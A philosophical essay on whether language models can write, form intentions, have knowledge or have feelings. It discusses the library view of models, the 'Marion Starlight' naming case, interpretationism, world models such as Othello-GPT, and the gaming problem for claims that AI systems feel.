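Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant, argues in Inframethodology's *Real Writing* that something can produce sensible sentences without being able to write. He imagines three bags of paper slips, one holding names such as "Zahra", another holding phrases such as "wants to be a", and the third holding professions. Drawing a slip from each bag always gives a sensible sentence, but nobody would say that the bags can write. Basbøll was arguing with the philosopher David Gunkel, who grants that ChatGPT has nothing it wishes to say but holds that it produces writing because it outputs sequences of words. By that standard the bags produce writing too,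 so the standard is too generous.

Besides lacking intentions, Basbøll's bags can't produce a requested sentence or revise one. If we want a sentence about Linda, we are as likely to get one about Sami. The bags would therefore fail the tests of skill whatever we think about meaning.

The theologian Paul Griffiths, in *Ghosts and Dolls* (2025), goes furthest in separating writing from thought. He uses "writing" to mean arranging words into a legible text, whatever does the arranging. He points out that people often speak and write without accompanying thought, as when a lecturer improvises or a couple exchange endearments. We notice ourselves thinking about words mostly when we get stuck. His example is a fluent writer of English who attempts a paragraph in French about hope, changes *espoir* to *espérance* throughout, and can't tell whether she has improved it. If only words accompanied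 by thought counted as real writing, her fluent English would be an imitation of the real writing she does when she struggles in French.

Griffiths is right that a writer needn't have a thought behind each sentence, and Ryle's regress argument supports this. But people can intend things without thinking about them. A driver who discusses Kant all the way through London still intends to get across the city. So fluency doesn't show that a writer could lack intentions altogether.

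### Meaning borrowed from a library

Van Woudenberg and colleagues think ChatGPT's ranking of probable next words can explain everything it does, so we have no reason to credit it with intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald test whether an explanation without intentions can cover everything. They start from a proposal by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors, who call language models a "cultural technology" that, like a library or a printing press, passes on what people have written and adds no new ideas. Shalizi's view of models as mechanized tradition is closely related. Lederman and Mahowald develop a version of Gopnik's proposal called bibliotechnism, which also says that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

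New text is an obvious difficulty for this library view. If a photocopier copies "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the copy means something because whoever wrote the original meant something by it, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call the writer's meaning basic and the copy's derivative. If models have no intentions, any meaning in their text must be derivative. But when a model writes a sentence that nobody has written before, there is no original for it to copy.

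They answer by working up from simpler machines.

| How a machine produces text | What the text means, in Lederman and Mahowald's view |
|---|---|
| It copies long passages | Words and sentences both borrow their meaning from the originals |
| It picks single words at random | Each word borrows a meaning, but the sentences have none |
| It chooses each word by looking at the one or two before it | Short phrases may mean something, but longer sentences probably don't |
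| It takes a human sentence and swaps the names | "Plato was born in 1564" is new and false, but it means something |
| It is a modern language model | Words and whole new sentences both have borrowed meaning |

A machine that picks words at random will occasionally produce a sensible sentence, but only by luck. The name-swapper is different because it reliably passes on the structure of the sentence it started from. Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test for this. The output should reliably have a given property if the source text has it, and lack that property if the source text lacks it.

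The property can't be good grammar alone, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical and means nothing. They propose intelligibility, which a string of words has if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Language models pass the test because they learn from intelligible text, nearly always produce it, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit from human writing both the meanings of its words and whatever joins them into a sentence.

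This is a good defence of the library view, but it gives up the claim needed to show that models lack the skill of writing. A machine that arranges old words into new, intelligible sentences is composing, even if all the meaning of those sentences comes from other people. Much of the meaning in human writing also comes from other people. When a writer today uses the name "Shakespeare", it refers to him because people in his own time gave him that name.

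### A name for something new

Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that they think the library view can't easily handle. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a name for the person and tell them some facts. It told them about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take Starlight to be Robespierre. They think models could also manage a second task, in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it.

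The argument runs as follows:

1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre.
2. Nothing in the training text uses that name for him, so the name can't have borrowed its reference from there.
3. On a standard theory, which comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing.
4. If the model had no intentions, nobody intended this name for Robespierre.
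5. So either the model had an intention, or we need a new theory of how names work, or the name refers to nobody after all.

A defender of the library view could look for a human intention somewhere else in the process. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places, one of which is post-training, where human raters' judgments influence the model. But they expect that a base model could also do the task well enough, and the case for its names meaning something would be equally strong.

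The developers' purpose might also give the names meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that no one has ever thought of, and the reading means something because the maker intended any number on the display to stand for a temperature. Perhaps OpenAI had a similarly general intention for ChatGPT. But if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if the names meant something in one copy and nothing in the other.

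A third possibility is that the user supplies the intention, presumably intending the new name to refer to the person the text describes. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a machine that feeds random words to a model and happens to produce their prompt. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything.

They find looking to the reader the most promising approach. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that a text can have meaning because of what someone could learn by reading it. But if a frog croaked only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like "rain", we could learn about the weather from the frog, yet it would not be speaking English.

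These replies are weaker than they look, because they depend on our judgments about very strange cases, and a defender of the library view can disagree with those judgments. It isn't clear that a name refers to anyone if a machine produced it in response to random words. In ordinary use, a company has built the model to produce meaningful text and a user has asked for a name, so human intentions are involved. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with a different answer, on which most of what models write means something but the new names do not. The drawback is that we would have to call part of a perfectly clear description meaningless.

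The claim that the name refers to Robespierre is also doubtful. Louis de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day, and the details that Lederman and Mahowald quote don't clearly rule him out. We could ask a human writer whom she had in mind, but a model may have had nobody in mind. Murray Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot playing twenty questions need not settle on an object at the start. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. Researchers could check whether the model had chosen Robespierre by looking inside it for features that represent him before the name appears, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". The picture is a better example because anyone can see which part the model has named.

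### Beliefs as explanations

Lederman and Mahowald prefer the simpler solution that models do have beliefs and intentions, in an undemanding sense. Interpretationism is the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions, covers many circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing, because we can't tell when an apple will want to fall until it falls. "She wants coffee" predicts that she will go to the café, that she won't want a sixth cup, and that she may be back tomorrow. Physics could in principle predict her movements more exactly, but no one could do the calculation.

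The same reasoning applies to a model. If we tell one that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Its parameters and training explain this completely, but nobody could use them to predict what it will write about Lu. We can easily predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. If the model wrongly states that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can likewise expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge.

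This answers the argument that next-word probabilities explain everything, because a complete physical explanation of the woman in the café doesn't show that she has no desire for coffee. Van Woudenberg and colleagues also object that if a model produces a racist text and we say it believed what it wrote, we should be prepared to blame it, yet it can't feel remorse. They also ask why, if useful predictions are enough to give a chatbot beliefs, the same shouldn't be true of people. Interpretationists would say that it is true of people, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Block's machine is also awkward for interpretationists. It would behave exactly like someone with beliefs, and its table would be far too big for anyone to use to predict its behavior, so an interpretationist seems bound to say that it has beliefs.

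The new names, then, give modest support to the idea that models have intentions, but only for readers who already find interpretationism plausible. But the writing exercise also called for only a modest sort of intention, one that directs the student towards one text and not another. The plan that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude did something like this when it shaped a line of verse to end in "rabbit". This doesn't require consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald note that on many theories even fish have beliefs, and that few people fear fish will become superintelligent.

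### Does a model know what it is writing about?

Someone can know how to write without understanding the subject. A ghostwriter who knows nothing about football can write a readable page about a cup final, though a fan will soon notice his ignorance. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L.A. Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, propose that language models have a limited kind of knowledge, which they call instrumental knowledge. A model has it if it gives suitable answers, mostly true and relevant, to a wide enough range of requests. People also have what Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge, which depends on a world model, a mental representation that keeps the structure of real objects and processes so that a person can use it to work out what would happen.

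Researchers asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it said eight times out of ten that the cube would balance more easily on the sphere. Anyone who pictures the objects will give the same answer to both questions. GPT-4 may instead have judged which phrase sounded more plausible from how often such words occur together, which works less well for rarer words. GPT-4 is an old model, but the example shows how to test whether a model's answer depends on the objects or on the words used for them.

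Yildirim and Paul also discuss evidence that a language model can acquire a world model from text. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, using only lists of moves from randomly played games. Researchers could still read the state of the whole board from the model's activations, and when they changed this internal board, the model's predictions changed to match the new position. The model had therefore learned something about the game that produced the lists.

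Yildirim and Paul are careful about how far the Othello result extends. Othello has 64 squares, each with its own token, and the network trained on more than a million examples. Ordinary life has no such neat list of parts. In a study of colours, the similarities between colour words in models correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the similarities that people see. Yildirim and Paul expect most of what models know to be instrumental, with partial worldly knowledge mixed in.

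Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson reject even this in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024). They argue that a map does not know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They say the same of language models, which perform our tasks and have none of their own. They call ChatGPT a "pretend subject" that real subjects built to seem like one of them.

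They also argue that prediction can never amount to understanding causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, and repeat can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside is making the pattern, or what would change it. They think people get the idea of making something happen from their own actions and from watching other people's, and that no amount of prediction could supply it. In their view, Yildirim and Paul must take three leaps of faith, supposing that a model of something can become the thing itself, that detecting patterns can lead to causal knowledge, and that language models are agents.

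The example of the lights shows that someone can predict without understanding, but it leaves open whether trying to predict could lead to understanding. The Othello network was in the same position as the person watching the wall, and it developed a representation of the board. Admittedly, it was the researchers who changed that board, and the network never moved a piece for reasons of its own. But models no longer learn only by prediction. In training by trial and reward, a model that writes a program, sees it fail and fixes it is learning from the consequences of what it did.

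The comparison with a map has a similar weakness. Somebody has to read a map, whereas the Othello network itself uses its internal board to choose the next move. Goddu and colleagues could reply, correctly, that it does so only for our purposes. A ghostwriter also works for someone else's purposes, but unlike a model, he has a life outside the job. If knowledge requires needs and aims of one's own, as they seem to think, then models have no knowledge, and better writing won't change that. But if knowledge consists in using a representation to get things right, models appear to have some. The experiments can't show which of these ideas of knowledge is correct.

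### Fluent talk about feelings

Even a model that understood what it wrote about might feel nothing. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was conscious. Basbøll wrote in Inframethodology (2022) that the model's skill with language had persuaded him. When a person tells us in detail that she is frightened, that is normally good evidence that she is, but the same words from a language model are much weaker evidence.

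Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, two philosophers who work on animal minds, describe what they call the gaming problem. Human writing is full of descriptions of fear, pain and longing, and of much discussion about how to tell whether others have such feelings. A system trained on this writing can reproduce the signs people look for whether or not it feels anything, and without trying to fool anyone.

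Evidence strongly supports a claim only if we are much more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with feelings would describe fear convincingly 95 times in 100, and a model without them 90 times in 100. Someone who gave a model a 10 per cent chance of having feelings should raise this to about 10.5 per cent after reading a convincing description.

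Animals don't present the same problem, because they can't have learned from text how an animal in pain behaves. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported an experiment in which they gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a kind of shell they liked less, which suggests that they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell and not just flinching. This doesn't prove that crabs feel pain.

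The gaming problem applies to a model that composes new text as well as to a store of text. If a model returned a dead diarist's account of fear, the feeling would have been the diarist's. A new account, composed to fit the conversation, is no better evidence that the model feels fear. Novelists write convincing accounts of griefs they have never felt. Writing in the voice of a frightened person is part of the skill, and a model that can write a moving speech for a widowed lighthouse keeper can write one for itself. As its writing improves, its descriptions of feeling will become more convincing, but they won't be better evidence that it feels anything.

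A model's denials that it has feelings are no more reliable than its claims to have them, because post-training can teach it to make either just as easily. Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that ChatGPT has no beliefs and mention that it says so when asked, but its answer should count for very little.

A serious argument on the other side is that children also learn from other people how to talk about pain, and we don't dismiss what they tell us for that reason. Griffiths adds that we apply words like "think" to human beings and whatever resembles them, and that we have at present no way of knowing whether machines have experiences. He compares the refusal to take their writing seriously with the prejudice that led the Brontë sisters to publish under men's names. A reader's letter in The Lamp objects that the Brontës had inner lives which people refused to recognise, whereas AI systems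 have none. The comparison is a poor one, but the letter assumes that AI systems have no inner lives, which is the point in dispute. A better reply to the argument about children is that a baby cries long before it can talk and has a nervous system like ours, so we have other evidence that its later words describe something real.

The strongest argument for feelings in models starts from the Othello network, which learned to predict moves by reconstructing the board that produced them. People talk about pain partly because they feel it, so a model that gets good enough at predicting what people in pain will say might develop internal states that work much as pain does in us.

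This could be true, but representing a state is different from being in it. The Othello network contains a pattern that corresponds to a board, not an actual board, and a novelist can know how a widow would feel without mourning anybody. However, the distinction is harder to draw for a mind than for a board. If a state had all the effects of fear on what a system noticed, avoided and chose, some philosophers would say that the system was afraid. Others would say that it only worked as if it were, and better writing from the system wouldn't settle the disagreement.

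Evidence from inside a model might avoid the gaming problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model reported the thought and named the concept about a fifth of the time. Claude could not have produced these correct answers just by imitating what people usually say about themselves, because the answers depended on what Lindsey had inserted. The results show that a model can sometimes report its own internal states, though it doesn't necessarily feel them.

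The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have suggested instead keeping a system from learning anything about consciousness and then seeing whether it comes up with the idea for itself. This would be very hard to do with a language model, because people mention their feelings in nearly everything they write, from novels to product reviews. Removing all that text would leave poor material for learning to write.
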